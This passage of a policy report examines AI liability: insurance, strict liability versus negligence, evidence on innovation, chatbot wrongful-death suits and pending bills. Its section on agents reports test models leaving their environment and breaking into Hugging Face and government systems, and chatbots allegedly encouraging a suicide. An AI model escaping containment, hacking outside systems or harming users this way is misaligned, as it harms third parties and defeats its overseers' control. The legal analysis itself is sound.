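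*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) warns that insurers' retreat could hold back the use of AI, and proposes four policies to strengthen the AI insurance market. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Tech Policy Press), by contrast, predicts that insurers' reluctance will push the industry towards clearer safety standards. That could happen if insurers offered cover again to companies that met the standards, but a blanket exclusion treats careful and careless companies alike. It also mainly affects deployers such as the boiler-repair firm, which may decide to do without a chatbot, while Tamarack can go on training models.

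Much less is public about frontier developers' insurance. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The company had also promised some uncapped indemnities, and its insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Most policies would not help in a catastrophe, because they exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

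New insurers are filling part of the gap. In a blog post about the article, Trout names Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Established firms such as Munich Re and Chubb also have AI products. At the end of 2025, these products covered only small and medium-sized accidents that hurt a company's own customers. Trout expects insurance to improve safety least for these accidents, because a company whose product keeps hurting its customers will lose them even without insurance.

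### A billion dollars and a trillion

The amount of cover matters as much as who sells it. The table compares the main figures with two sizes of disaster.

| Cover | Share of $1 billion of harm | Share of $1 trillion of harm |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million, Trout's "worse" mandate | 10% | 0.01% |
| $500 million, above which AI catastrophe cover probably runs out | 50% | 0.05% |
| $2 billion, Trout's "better" mandate | All | 0.2% |
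| $20 billion, about the most any company can buy | All | 2% |

Insurance could pay for a $1 billion disaster if the law created enough coverage, but not for a $1 trillion one. US property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in spare capital, which they also hold to cover fires and hurricanes.

An insurer with a $2 billion limit loses $2 billion whether the harm is $2 billion or $1 trillion. Like a developer that can't pay for all the harm it causes, it will pay to make disasters rarer but not to stop a large one from becoming enormous. Insurance still helps if the precautions that prevent large disasters also prevent enormous ones, and Trout expects a good deal of overlap. For the remaining risk, Trout has suggested that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a premium. The premium would work like a tax, and officials would have to estimate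 the risk, as juries would in Weil's scheme.

### Whether safer developers pay less

The best evidence that insurance was making AI safer would be lower premiums for more careful developers. Suppose Tamarack and a competitor sell similar models to similar customers, but only Tamarack isolates its test machines and lets outsiders examine its models before release. Tamarack's premium should be lower by enough to make those practices worth their cost. Over several years, the developers with the lowest premiums should also have the fewest serious incidents.

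Nuclear insurers pass part of this test. They add surcharges after inspecting a plant, and their ratings broadly agree with the government's own safety reports. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* describes how cyber insurers send applicants a long questionnaire about their safeguards and charge less for good answers. AI insurers could copy this procedure, but they would need different questions. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports a claim by Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to give underwriters evidence for pricing AI, that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents.

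Insurers' profits alone would be little evidence that insurance makes up for what developers cannot pay. An insurer could make money by basing each developer's premium on its revenue and excluding catastrophes from coverage. Tamarack would then pay the same premium whether or not it isolated its test machines.

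## Whether liability holds back innovation or redirects it

If Tamarack's premium doesn't depend on how careful the company is, the surest way to lower it is to do less business. Opponents of wider liability expect lawsuits to have a similar effect, depriving the public of useful products while adding little safety. Supporters expect companies to put their effort into safer products instead. Economists have found both effects in other industries.

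### What wider liability could cost

Strict liability can stop a release that would do more good than harm, because the developer pays for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit. Let $B$ be the total benefit of a release, $s$ the share of it that the developer earns, and $H$ the expected harm to outsiders. Society gains from the release if $B$ is larger than $H$, but under strict liability the developer goes ahead only if

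$$s \times B > H$$

If Tamarack earns a fifth of the benefit, it will cancel a release that would do $500 million of good and $150 million of expected harm, because it would earn only $100 million. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it gives more weight to these "externalized benefits". Galasso and Luo note in *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2016) that companies already tend to do too little research, because others share in what they discover.

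Another worry is that liability leaves technical questions to judges and juries. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball discusses a San Francisco jury that found against the maker of the weedkiller Roundup, although the Environmental Protection Agency had not classified it as a cause of cancer. Another 154,000 suits followed, costing the company more than $10 billion. Ball wrote in a comment that deciding such questions this way is "just no way to run a civilization". He also predicts that lawyers would stretch any law about catastrophic AI harm to cover ordinary accidents.

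Small companies may find this harder to bear than Tamarack does. In AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, points out that large labs have teams to track 50 states' laws, while smaller ones may not. Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, complains in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* that private suits invite bad-faith claims. Its most extreme example is a Tennessee law under which a company that knowingly trains a model to give emotional support could face a felony charge, $150,000 in damages and an order to shut the model down.

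An open-weight developer gives its model away and earns almost nothing from most of the people who use it, so its $s$ is close to zero. Under a strict liability rule that covered open releases, the developer could still owe damages for any harm they cause with it.

Liability can also make products worse. Galasso and Luo cite a study of elderly Americans with serious heart disease that found medical spending fell by 5% to 9% after states limited doctors' liability, with no substantial change in deaths or complications. Some of the earlier treatment had presumably protected doctors from lawsuits rather than helped patients. An AI developer could similarly protect itself by making its chatbot refuse to discuss medicines, which would make the chatbot less useful.

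The last objection is that if American lawsuits slow Tamarack down, a Chinese competitor that fears no comparable suits can catch up. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes a September 2026 Senate hearing at which Republicans including Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed that the United States must not fall behind.

### Proposals for immunity

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the RISE Act, in full the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, in June of that year. It would protect a developer when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional uses its model to serve a client and the model makes an error. If a doctor asked Tamarack's model for a dose and the answer killed the patient, the family could sue the doctor but not Tamarack. To qualify, Tamarack would have to publish three things:

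- a model card, which describes the model's training data, test results, limitations and safeguards
- the model specification, meaning the instructions that shape its behaviour, including those that users don't normally see
- a clear account, for professionals, of how the model is known to fail and what it is suitable for.

Tamarack could withhold parts of the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each omission in writing. It would have 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way for the model to fail. If it missed the deadline and someone got hurt as a result, it would lose its immunity. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

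In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the senator says that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI". That is fair, because the neighbour could still sue over advice the chatbot gave the homeowner directly, and most of the disasters that worry Weil don't involve a professional serving a client. The bill also gives Tamarack a reason to reveal its model's weaknesses, which ordinary liability may not. But once Tamarack has disclosed a weakness, the threat of a suit gives it little reason to fix it, and a doctor who double-checks a dose still can't retrain the model.

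SB 3444, the Illinois bill that OpenAI backed, dealt with much larger harm. It would shield frontier developers from liability when a model killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or did over $1 billion of property damage, even by helping someone make a biological or nuclear weapon (Munis, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, 2026). To qualify, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements, or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

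Like the Future of Life Institute's bill, this one changes liability abruptly at a threshold, but it lowers liability for larger disasters instead of raising it. The families of 99 victims could sue Tamarack for carelessness, while the families of 100 would have to prove recklessness. Worries about start-ups and defensive design don't explain why a company should owe less for a bigger disaster. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and Weil told Munis that it was "pretty indefensible". *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reports that in May OpenAI told the Illinois Senate it did not support the shield and had endorsed the bill for other reasons. OpenAI joined Anthropic in backing a different bill, SB 315, which requires outside audits of developers' safety plans.

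Other proposals offer immunity in return for good conduct. California's SB 813 would have shielded developers that met standards set by independent bodies. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that some states are considering protection for companies that follow recognised risk-management practices. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball would accept either a regulator or a set of industry standards in return for a safe harbour.

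Ball's more adventurous idea is to replace most tort claims with contracts, which AI systems would negotiate for each customer. A florist might get generous cover from Tamarack and a hospital much less. The neighbour has no contract with anyone, so her compensation would depend on terms that Tamarack and the repair firm had agreed without her. Ball says the contracts could provide for people like her, and that legislators could set minimum terms. Ball also says the scheme wouldn't suit something like an accidental pandemic, and that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent one. Ball's view on that point is close to that of van der Merwe and colleagues, who want regulation as well.

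### What supporters of liability reply

Weil (2025) replies to Frazier in *The Case for AI Liability* that if AI is as valuable as they both think, developers will have strong reasons to build it even when they pay for all the harm. The inequality partly supports this. A release that did $10 billion of good and $150 million of harm would earn Tamarack $2 billion, so liability wouldn't stop it. The objection matters for releases where the harm is smaller than the total benefit but larger than the developer's share of that benefit.

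A negligence rule can lead to the opposite mistake, allowing a release whose remaining harm exceeds its benefit. Which rule leads to worse mistakes depends on how much of AI's value developers capture and how much harm remains after due care, and nobody has good figures for either.

Strict liability also leaves juries with fewer technical questions, because they no longer have to decide how a careful developer would have behaved. Ball's complaint about unqualified juries is therefore a better argument against negligence than against strict liability. Weil similarly argues that a strict liability rule has no list of requirements that could vary among the 50 states. The rules on damages and causation would still vary, however. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, adds that courts adjusted tort law for the internet without reinventing it, and that judges and juries can weigh support for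 a new industry against consumers' safety. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, think courts could make negligence more predictable too, by judging developers against published standards and on records such as test results, so that a careful developer could prepare its defence in advance.

Ball's examples of innovations that flourished under legal protection include COVID vaccines and rocket launches, both of which were also regulated. The Food and Drug Administration had to authorise the vaccines, and a launch company needs a federal licence and insurance against claims by third parties. These examples support replacing liability with regulation, which Ball is willing to consider, but not removing liability without a replacement.

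A Chinese company that sells its model in the United States can be sued there too. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would require foreign developers to name an American agent to receive lawsuits. Jamie Lanphear, a product liability lawyer at Reed Smith, notes that the bill would let victims collect from the business that deployed a model if the developer was beyond a court's reach. That would give the boiler-repair firm a good reason to avoid a cheap model from a company nobody can sue. Lanphear doubts that the bill will pass as written. It also wouldn't stop a Chinese developer from overtaking Tamarack in the rest of the world, which is closer to what the senators fear. How much that matters depends on how far lawsuits would slow Tamarack.

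### The record in other industries

In theory, liability can either raise or lower spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer and the businesses that build on its model. Making the developer liable directly increases spending on safety, but it also reduces everyone's profits, which leaves less money for safety. Either effect can be larger. The developer may also pass the cost on to the other businesses through higher fees.

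Companies that fear lawsuits might do less research, do different research, or do the same research but release the product later. People on both sides of the AI debate tend to describe all three as effects on "innovation", but the main studies measured different things. Viscusi and Moore compared large American manufacturers in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993). Galasso and Luo studied medical devices in the 2016 paper on malpractice reform, in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019), which covers implants, and in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), which covers lawsuits against device makers.

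| Study | Comparison | Estimate | Effect it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viscusi and Moore | Manufacturers with higher and lower liability costs, 1980s | Liability costs raised research intensity by 15% at the sample average | Amount of research |
| Galasso and Luo on malpractice | States with and without caps on damages for pain and suffering, 1985–2005 | About 14% fewer medical instrument patents with caps | Amount and kind of research |
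| Galasso and Luo on implants | Implants and other medical devices, before and after 1990 | 36% fewer implant patents | Amount of research |
| Galasso and Luo on device lawsuits | Product categories that did and didn't attract suits | Fewer new products, but no fall in patents | Time of release |

Viscusi and Moore's 15% is an average. Research rose with liability costs when those costs were low or moderate, and fell when they were very high. The link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which makes sense if companies were trying to avoid suits over defective designs. But the study compared companies at roughly one time, so it can't rule out that companies that invent a lot of products attract more claims.

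The malpractice study has a better design, because states adopted caps at different times. Caps reduce what doctors can lose, so the fall in patents that followed suggests that liability had been encouraging invention. Galasso and Luo argue that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that make injuries less likely, which gives inventors a reason to develop them. This fits the finding that the fall was much larger in surgery and orthopaedics, where patients often sue, than in dentistry and optics, where they seldom do. Caps had no such effect on patents for measuring and testing instruments outside medicine. They also had no significant effect on the most cited or least cited fifth of patents, so liability seems to have encouraged inventions of middling importance rather than breakthroughs.

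The implants study found the opposite. In the 1980s Vitek made the leading artificial jaw joint, which contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material. The joints began to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. More than 1,600 patients and spouses then sued DuPont, which had earned a few thousand dollars in total from the joints. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it over $40 million.

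DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind, and other big suppliers also left. In a survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Galasso and Luo left jaw and breast implants out of their estimate, so the 36% fall in patenting was in devices such as heart valves and hip joints, which hadn't prompted the suppliers to leave. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could buy from other suppliers. Congress exempted the suppliers in 1998, and patenting recovered gradually four or five years later. It didn't rise above its old trend, so the missing inventions probably weren't just delayed. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting any gain from fewer failed implants.

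The 2024 study is the best evidence that liability delays product releases. It found that lawsuits led to fewer new devices in the categories they concerned, while patenting continued. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Galasso and Luo describe the slowdown as temporary and associate litigation with safer products. This looks more like companies delaying and revising their products than abandoning a field.

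Customer demand can lead companies to develop safer technology without lawsuits. In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, Galasso and Luo found that after news reports in 2009 that CT scanners had given patients too much radiation, companies developed more technology to reduce the dose and launched more new products, because customers had become more worried about radiation. Demand has this effect when the people at risk, or their doctors, choose the product. The neighbour didn't choose Tamarack's chatbot, so her fear of carbon monoxide wouldn't have reduced Tamarack's sales.

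Viscusi's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* lists private planes among the products best known for liability claims. American companies delivered nearly 18,000 private and business planes in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986. Manufacturers blamed the decline on lawsuits over planes that had been flying for decades. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most suits over small planes and parts more than 18 years old. Cessna then resumed production, and by 2000 the industry was delivering almost 3,000 planes a year.

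This suggests that liability had kept some products off the market, but it is weaker evidence than the medical studies. Fuel prices, recessions and a large stock of used planes had also hurt sales, and there is no comparison group to separate their effects from that of liability. It is also weak evidence about research, since Cessna restarted production with updated versions of old models.

### What carries over to AI

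Like DuPont, Tamarack sells a general-purpose input to many industries. Galasso and Luo expect such a supplier to stop selling to its riskiest customers when harm is hard to predict and the customers are small companies that would go bankrupt if sued, and they name AI as a natural setting for this. If suits over medical advice cost Tamarack more than its medical customers pay, it can bar medical uses. Start-ups that built diagnostic tools on its model would then have to find another supplier or close.

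Tamarack's own research might hardly change. DuPont and the other material suppliers patented as much as before, because implants accounted for a tiny part of their sales. Suits over everyday harm could likewise remove useful applications while Tamarack went on training larger models, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that liability will slow frontier AI. Tamarack would find it harder to escape liability for a model that breaks out of a test and attacks a hospital. With no responsible customer to drop, it would have to change the model or the way it runs tests.

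The more hopeful result, that liability redirects research, depended on injuries being frequent. Surgeons knew roughly which injuries patients sued over and could choose devices that prevented those injuries. Chatbot developers are starting to get similar information from the suits against them. But no one has sued over an AI-assisted epidemic, and a developer can't count the epidemics that a new safeguard prevents. Lawsuits may therefore improve chatbots' medical advice long before they produce better methods of keeping a model under control.

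Weil's punitive damages are meant to change that by making a small accident very expensive. An award of $10 billion would certainly influence developers, but it might also raise their liability costs into the range where Viscusi and Moore found that firms did less research. Their figures come from manufacturers whose accident risks insurers could price, however, and nobody knows where that range begins for AI.

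Timelines from medicine and aviation are also hard to apply to AI. Most of the fall in patents after malpractice reform came more than five years later, and frontier developers replace their models much faster. An 18-year limit on lawsuits, like the one for aircraft, would make almost no difference to a developer that retires each model after two years, although it could matter for model weights that people keep copying.

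A lawsuit that delays a better heart valve hurts the patients who need one. But if the fear of a lawsuit delays an AI model that its own developer doesn't understand, the delay may be what supporters of liability wanted, provided the developer uses the time to find out what the model can do.

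## Whether the law reaches harm done by chatbots and AI agents

Lawsuits can delay or improve a model only if courts will hold somebody liable for what the model does. Two groups of American cases are testing whether they will. Families have sued chatbot makers over deaths they blame on conversations with the chatbots. A nonprofit and the state of California have sued OpenAI because its AI agents broke into another company's computers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report* (2025) distinguishes agents from earlier AI systems by their ability to pursue particular goals on their own. Agents are harder for the law to deal with than chatbots, because hacking laws were written for human hackers and tort law is strongest when somebody has been physically injured.

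### The chatbot suits

In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, that October. She alleged that the company had designed the chatbots to pass for real people and keep children talking, and that it hadn't warned parents of the danger. She also sued Google, alleging that it had contributed to the technology behind the app. Character Technologies replied that the app was a service rather than a product, and that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words.

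In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She wasn't prepared to rule at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of a proper check on users' ages, but not for complaints about ideas expressed in the conversations. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* calls the classification of AI as a product "a turning point in tech regulation". That overstates the importance of a single early ruling, because a judge who is deciding whether to dismiss a case has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and other courts don't have to follow a trial judge's reasoning.

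The line between design and ideas would matter to the neighbour with carbon monoxide poisoning. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable because it didn't regard the information in a book as a product. Tamarack would argue that advice about a vent isn't a product either. The neighbour would answer that her complaint is about a missing safety filter, which is a matter of design. Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the supplier of a component, which should help the neighbour because Tamarack supplied the model inside the repair firm's chatbot.

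Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. Because the parties didn't publish the terms, other developers can't tell what the case cost.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged the suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI had cut short its safety tests to release the model sooner. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, saying that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had broken the terms of use. This defence rests mostly on causation, and it could succeed even if the courts agreed that ChatGPT is a product. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed within three months of the Raines' complaint.

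Most of these plaintiffs are chatbot users or their relatives. Suits by third parties bear more directly on catastrophic misuse. AI Law Wiki's *News May 12 2026* (2026) describes a wrongful death and product liability suit against OpenAI by the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Courts often treat a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation, unless the defendant should have foreseen it. If she overcomes that obstacle, her case would help the victims of a terrorist who had used Tamarack's model. Florida's attorney general has also accused OpenAI over the shooting. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*, he wants a new law imposing heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes, which suggests some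 doubt that existing law is enough.

### Why the companies changed their chatbots

Both companies made their chatbots safer for teenagers after families sued. The table sets the main changes beside what else was happening.

| Date | Change | Events around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI promises new protections for minors and adds a pop-up that directs users to a suicide helpline | Garcia sues the same week |
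| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers | Two families in Texas sue the same week |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | The Raines sue in August; in September the Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry and senators hear from bereaved parents |
| November 2025 | Character.AI bars under-18s from open-ended conversations | In October California enacts a law on companion chatbots and senators propose a ban on AI companions for minors |

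The 2024 changes are the better evidence that lawsuits work, because the companies faced much less political pressure then, though Character Technologies was probably preparing some of them before anyone sued. By late 2025, the effect of the suits can't be separated from the effect of other pressures. The Senate proposal, which Roll Call (2025) reported on 28 October, would have made companies check users' ages and created criminal penalties for some conversations with children. Character Technologies announced its ban the next day. It can't have drawn up the ban overnight, but its stated reasons included news reports and questions from regulators.

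Meta is a rough comparison, because it restricted its chatbots' conversations with teenagers in August 2025 after a Reuters investigation into its internal rules, rather than after a suit over a death. Publicity can therefore be enough to make a company change its chatbot. But the chatbot suits also drew a lot of publicity, and some of the parents who testified to senators were plaintiffs. Lawsuits most likely led to the first changes and helped create the political pressure behind the later ones. How much the companies feared damages is unknown.

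Character Technologies' ban also resembles DuPont's withdrawal from medical implants. The company said under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users, so it could remove its riskiest customers without losing many users. OpenAI's parental controls are closer to the redesign that supporters of liability hope for. Neither change obviously affected how powerful a model either company would train next.

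### The agents that broke into other systems

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face said it had found an intruder in its data-processing systems and suspected an AI agent. The company learned whose agent it was only the following week, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. On 21 July OpenAI announced that models it was testing had left their test environment and carried out the attack. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cites an investigation by METR, which found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged messages about the attack and roughly 700 had carried it out. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after someone notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

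By the end of September, AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their models had hacked outside companies or government websites, Roll Call reported. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says Senator Josh Hawley read out a list of recent targets at a hearing. The list included the US Commerce and Education departments, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Australian government, and various companies and universities. The fake tip to the police, which Anthropic disclosed in October, involved a kind of harm that is difficult even to price.

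None of these reports describes any physical injury. Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff because it had to investigate the break-in and secure its systems, but it filed neither of the two suits over the attack. The reports also don't mention any payment to Hugging Face, though it and OpenAI may have dealt with the cost privately. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) notes that OpenAI promised to support a joint investigation, and Hugging Face may well have preferred cooperation to a court case.

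A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued instead, on 29 September. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by entering Hugging Face's systems, using data from them and introducing a "computer contaminant" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Such an order could change how OpenAI tests models more than damages would, because disobeying it would put the company in contempt of court.

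LASST may be the wrong plaintiff, however. The computer crime law lets the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data sue, and LASST is neither, so it needs another legal basis for its suit. California should find this easier, since a state can usually enforce its laws without having suffered a loss. On 16 November, it sued OpenAI over the same attack. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's response: "This lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI".

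### Why existing law may miss this harm

If 700 OpenAI employees had broken into Hugging Face as part of their work, OpenAI would probably be liable even if it had supervised them carefully, because employers are liable for the wrongs their employees commit on the job. This rule doesn't cover an AI agent, which isn't a legal person and so can't commit a legal wrong. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI itself did something unlawful.

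The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, already lets victims sue for their losses, but they have to show that somebody intended to get into a system without permission. Roll Call reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that this standard was written with human offenders in mind. OpenAI meant to test its models and presumably did not intend to enter Hugging Face's computers. The Act also rules out suits for negligent software design, the claim that would fit this case best.

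California's law requires that the defendant acted "knowingly". LASST tries to meet this requirement by alleging that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. LASST also relies on a California statute, in force since January 2026, that bars developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute prevents OpenAI from blaming its agents, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI knew what they were doing. If OpenAI really noticed nothing until after someone had told the FBI, that could help it argue that it didn't act knowingly, even though it makes the company look careless.

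Negligence doesn't require knowledge. Hugging Face would have a fairly strong case that a reasonable company would have isolated its tests better and noticed the attack sooner. A more careful developer would be harder to sue. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence can deal with risks that remain despite reasonable care. Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree on this question.

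Even a careless developer may escape paying for much of the damage, because negligence law often doesn't compensate strangers for purely financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a leak near Los Angeles had driven thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses lost their customers. California's highest court turned down the businesses' negligence claims because the leak hadn't injured their people or damaged their property. Suppose an agent takes a company like Hugging Face offline for a day, and this costs each of the 10,000 firms that rely on it $20,000. The total loss is

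$$10{,}000 \times \$20{,}000 = \$200\text{ million}$$

but most of those firms could probably recover nothing in negligence, so a developer has no reason to count their losses when it decides how much to spend on containment. The hacked company itself has a better claim. It might still have to persuade a judge that copying or corrupting its data counts as damage to property, and courts disagree about that.

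Finally, the developer and the deployer can blame each other. Suppose the boiler-repair firm tells an agent built on Tamarack's model to find cheap parts, and the agent breaks into a supplier's stock system. Tamarack will say that the firm gave the agent too much freedom, and the firm will say that it asked only for boiler parts. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, as saying that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions. LASST avoids this problem because OpenAI both built and ran the agents. Most later victims of break-ins by AI agents are therefore likely to have a harder case than this first one.

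At the hearing, Ohm said that the common law, which judges develop case by case, is flexible enough to deal with new situations, and that state tort claims and the federal ban on unfair trade practices could both be used. Courts might, for instance, find that the developer was careless in choosing to run dangerous tests, or treat corrupted data as damaged property.

### What the bills in Congress would change

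Ohm was speaking on 30 September 2026 to a Senate subcommittee that Hawley chairs. Hawley, a Republican, told it that AI agents are products and that people who make them recklessly should be responsible for the damage. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined Hawley's invitation. The Democrats were more interested in compulsory safety standards. Andy Kim argued that voluntary commitments weren't enough. AI executives had signed such commitments at the White House the day before, and President Trump called them "morally binding". A court can't enforce a moral commitment, but a plaintiff might cite the document, which describes "layers of controls and audits", as evidence of what a reasonable developer does.

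Four federal proposals would change who pays. The oldest is the *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill from Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin. In a statement published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car and asked why parents should be able to sue over the car but not the AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, runs to nearly 300 pages and has similar liability rules, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Chris Murphy, would amend the federal hacking law. The fourth is Representative Lori Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, described in Targeted News Service's *Trahan Unveils CLAIM Act Discussion Draft to Hold AI Developers Accountable* (2026).

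| Proposal | Standard of fault | Who is liable | Who may sue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Negligence for careless design or warnings; strict liability for products in a dangerously defective condition | Developers; deployers that substantially modify or deliberately misuse a system, or that stand in for a developer who can't be made to pay | Individuals, classes of individuals, state and federal attorneys general | Introduced September 2025 |
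| Blackburn's draft | Negligence, strict liability and broken warranties, plus a duty of care for chatbots | Developers; deployers that substantially modify or deliberately misuse a system | Private claimants; federal regulators for the chatbot duty | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | For developers, lack of reasonable safeguards; for operators, knowing recklessness | Developers and operators, in civil and criminal law | State and federal attorneys general, and presumably victims of hacking | Announced October 2026 |
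| CLAIM Act | Liability even if the developer took reasonable care | Developers | People harmed, including third parties | Discussion draft, October 2026 |

The AI LEAD Act would help the families in the chatbot suits a lot. It would treat AI as a product and count financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress as harm. Judges could infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened. The bill includes "unexpected skills or behaviors" in a system's design, so a developer couldn't argue that it had never designed the behaviour that hurt someone. If a company argued that a danger was obvious, the court would presume that it wasn't obvious to a child. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier.

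But the bill fits Hugging Face's case badly. Its test is whether a product's design was defective at the time of "sale or distribution", and a model that escapes from an internal test hasn't been sold or distributed. A company may also be unable to sue under the bill. The developer liability section is headed "harm to business or consumer", but the enforcement section lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. A state could perhaps sue on behalf of people whose data the agents took. The drafters were evidently thinking of chatbots, and they could fix both problems with a few words.

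Blackburn's draft would also go further than the AI LEAD Act in other ways. It would fine companies up to $100,000 for some chatbot offences against minors, and at least $1 million a day for not taking part in compulsory federal evaluations of advanced AI. After two years, it would repeal Section 230, which protects online services from liability for what other people post. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg expects fights over how far the draft would override state law and how many new suits it would allow.

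Under the Hawley-Murphy bill, a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and hadn't taken reasonable steps to stop it, 葉 reports. On the known facts, OpenAI would have trouble avoiding liability under that test. Without the words "should have known", a developer could protect itself by not checking what its models can do. The bill could also deter a company that is too poor to pay for a disaster, since Murphy says that executives might go to prison. Prison is a severe penalty for something close to ordinary carelessness, and the plan Hawley described at the time of the hearing was instead about "reckless design".

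Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the CLAIM Act would impose strict liability and make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm done by agents. LaCasse (2026), in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports that Ohm would apply strict liability to developers and deployers only when a cyber incident involving AI causes death or serious physical injury. For other losses, he suggested a new right to sue under the hacking law. Hugging Face would need that new right, since nobody was injured. The strict liability bill for the states from the Future of Life Institute (2026) wouldn't help it, because the attack fell far short of a catastrophe.

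None of the four is close to becoming law. The US Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), the official version of the AI LEAD Act, went to the Judiciary Committee in September 2025. Blackburn hadn't formally introduced her draft when Barnes & Thornburg described it two days after its release. It isn't clear whether the Hawley-Murphy bill has been introduced. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators introduced it on 1 October, but LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to do so. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

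### Europe's new product liability law

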